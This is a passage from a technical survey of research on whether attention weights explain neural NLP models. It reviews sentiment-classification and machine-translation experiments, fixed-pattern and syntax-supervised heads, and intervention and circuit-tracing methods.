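Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from classifiers of reviews and question topics, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed. In one kind of network, the final attention layer weights whole sentences. Removing the largest weight was more likely to change the label than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. Part of this result is expected, because a review often makes its opinion clear in several places.

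They then removed items one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the label changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In every network with an encoder that processed the words in context before the attention layer, ranking by gradients took fewer removals than ranking by attention weights in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In networks without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and far fewer removals were enough to change the label.

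The encoder probably also explains much of what Jain and Wallace found. An LSTM can spread the verdict of a review over many positions. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" both contain that verdict, it makes little difference which one gets the weight, as in the example with equal value vectors. Removing the encoder makes the weights easier to interpret but lowers accuracy. On Yelp reviews, a network with one attention layer scored 62.3% with a recurrent encoder and 58.2% without one.

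Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace's search could choose new weights for each text separately, and an IMDB review has about 179 weights to adjust for a single output number. The search found weights that barely changed the final classifier's output, but no network had learned to produce them.

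Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the attention layer was needed at all. They trained networks with equal weights on every word and compared their F1 for the positive class with that of the ordinary networks. It fell only from 83.1 to 82.2 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and from 90.2 to 87.9 on IMDB. If equal weights work almost as well, changing the learned ones can't be expected to affect the results much. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the ordinary network from eight random starting points and found that the weights stayed surprisingly similar on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

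Next they trained a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere:

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how much the two networks' predictions differ, and the second, which training is meant to increase, measures how much their attention weights differ. The setting λ controls the balance between the two terms. This search also succeeded. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the new network had an F1 of 82.3, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.51 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). On IMDB, the F1 was 90.6 and the difference was 0.41. Weights found separately for each text could differ more, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated a real effect.

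In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. For the new network in this test, they used a larger λ, which made its weights differ even more.

| Source of the weights | Stanford Sentiment Treebank (F1) | IMDB (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 81.7 | 88.8 |
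| The original LSTM network | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| The network trained to attend elsewhere | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The original weights evidently favour informative words. But the last row is weaker evidence against the alternative network than it may seem. That network's LSTM can move information to the positions the network attends to, so its weights make sense only together with the LSTM, which the simple classifier doesn't have. The test therefore shows that ordinary weights are useful for finding opinion words, but not how far the original network depends on them.

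Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's finding that the weights correlate poorly with other measures, and they confirm that very different weights can give the same label. The two pairs disagree mainly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace require it to identify the words responsible for the prediction, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter also allow one plausible account among several.

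None of these tests concerns dependencies, though. The classifiers produce one weight for each word in a text and none for pairs of words. Large weights on "not" and "good" would show that both words mattered, but not that the network combined them. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone needs attention as an explanation when saliency methods already exist. That is a fair question about the importance of single words, but for links between words, self-attention at least provides a number for each pair, which a ranking of single words does not.

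### Why translation may differ

Equal weights work so well for sentiment partly because of how the attention layer computes them. In Serrano and Smith's networks, the weight of word i is proportional to

exp(cᵀ tanh(W hᵢ + b))

where hᵢ is the word's vector and c, W and b are learned parameters. The vector c plays the part of the query and is the same for every text. A word's score therefore depends only on its own vector, and other words affect its weight only through the total. The layer works much like a gate that turns each word up or down. The encoder could get nearly the same effect by giving unimportant words shorter vectors.

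A translation decoder can't replace attention in this way, because its query changes with every word it writes. When it writes "film" in "Le film n'était pas bon", it needs "film" from the source sentence, and when it writes "bon" it needs "good". No fixed scaling of the source vectors can favour a different word at each step. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) use this contrast to reconcile the conflicting findings. They found that altering the weights did little harm when a network classified a single text, but much more when it translated a text or compared two. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes their verdict as favourable to attention, but that verdict fits translation better than sentiment.

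Whether a large weight means that the network used the connection seems to depend more on the kind of query than on the task. In self-attention every word has its own query, even in a Transformer tuned for sentiment, so the results for LSTM classifiers may not apply to the networks in the previous section.

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) changed the attention weights of a German-to-English network. The network still produced 68% of the function words it had produced before, but only 21% of the content words. Cross-attention therefore matters a great deal for content words, while the decoder can often produce function words from the translation so far, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's noise test also suggested. An attention row for "of" or "the" is thus weaker evidence that the network used the connections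 it shows.

It also takes less to change the output in translation than in sentiment classification. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that almost anything might change the output when a network chooses from a whole vocabulary. Unlike a changed sentiment label, which is usually a different verdict, a changed word can be a harmless synonym.

### Fixed patterns and copied trees

Head pruning showed that a translation encoder can lose most of its heads. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) went further and replaced all but one head in each encoder layer with patterns that depend only on position, such as always attending to the previous word. Translation quality did not fall, and with little training data it rose by up to 3 BLEU points.

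*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced every self-attention head in the encoder and decoder with a fixed head that spreads its weight in a bell curve around a nearby position, whatever the words are. BLEU changed very little. Fixing cross-attention in the same way lowered BLEU substantially, but restoring a single learned cross-attention head recovered much of the loss.

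An encoder with only fixed heads can get a good BLEU score without learned links between source words, even though it can't direct attention from a verb to its object in one sentence and to something else in the next. An ordinary Transformer may still use its object heads, because the fixed-head networks were trained with their patterns from the start and could have learned other ways to combine words. The fixed patterns also carry information between words. If the heads in a six-layer encoder attended only to adjacent words, a word could still affect positions up to six places away, which covers most English dependencies. The encoder would handle longer dependencies less well, but they are too rare for the errors to lower an average BLEU score much.

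Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019), in *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, took the opposite approach by training one encoder head to attend from each word to its governor in a parser's tree while the Transformer learned to translate Czech into English. In a control experiment, the same head learned to attend from each word to the previous word instead. With neither of these added tasks, the network scored 36.66 BLEU.

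| Layer with the trained head | UAS of the dependency head (%) | BLEU with dependencies | BLEU with chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.85 | 36.60 | 38.14 |
| 2 | 90.78 | 38.01 | 38.06 |
| 3 | 91.18 | 37.87 | 37.85 |
| 4 | 91.43 | 37.67 | 37.70 |
| 5 | 91.56 | 37.60 | 37.47 |
| 6 | 91.46 | 37.67 | 37.54 |

The dependency head copies the parser well, scoring 82.53% against hand-annotated trees, compared with 86.28% for a dedicated parser. With the head in the second layer, translation improves by 1.35 points. But the chain (last column) gives the same improvement in every layer except the first, where it does much better, so the gain is not strong evidence that grammatical links help a network translate. Placing the head in the fifth layer also gives the most accurate trees but a smaller gain than placing it in the second.

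Pham and colleagues suggest that the chain may give the network clearer information about word order, or that the extra training may act as a general constraint that prevents overfitting. They also noticed that attention became much sharper, even in the layer's other heads. Both kinds of tree require one large weight per word, so the benefit could come from this sharpness, regardless of which word receives the weight.

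Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained a German-to-Czech network to alternate between translating sentences and writing out each word's governor. BLEU fell from 19.74 to about 17.6, close to the 17.51 it scored when the second task was just to count the source words, so the loss seems to come mainly from sharing the network between two tasks.

The chain experiment concerns the gain in translation quality and does not show what the network does with an accurate dependency head. Finding out would require disturbing that head's links after training and seeing which translations change.

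### Tracing and changing individual links

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention tables as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by intervening in the network. The simplest intervention removes a whole head. A more precise one would remove only a single term αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) from the head's output. In "The film was not good", researchers could remove what "good" receives from "not" in one head and check whether the predicted sentiment changes. Unlike masking "not", this leaves the word available to the other heads.

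A changed prediction would be direct evidence that the network used the connection, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret because another head may carry the same information. The result also depends on what replaces the missing term. Replacing it with zero can produce a vector unlike any that occurred in training, so Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights. Taking the replacement from a similar sentence, such as "The film was very good", keeps the vector realistic, but the test then measures the difference between "not" and "very" instead of the whole contribution of "not".

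*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace many links at once. The method replaces the feed-forward layers of a language model, which process each position separately, with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, it then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. These contributions form the edges of an attribution graph. An edge between two positions depends on both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a short vector produces only a weak edge. The graph also follows information through several layers, which helps with mixing.

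The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so the graph's designers test important edges by changing features in the original model. Even then, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

For questions about dependencies, the more serious limitation is that the method takes the attention weights from the original run as given. It can show that information about "not" reached "good", but not why the head attended to "not". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. A large term in that sum might come from a feature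 for adjectives at "good" and one for negation at "not". That would be much better evidence of a grammatical link than the weight alone, since a head that only attends to the previous word would give "not" the same weight for a different reason.

These studies examine general language models and don't score the graphs against a treebank. Scoring them would raise a problem that the pooling graph of the convolutional sentiment network also has. The nodes are features, and several can be active at the same word, so anyone scoring the graphs would first have to decide how to combine the edges between two words into one link.
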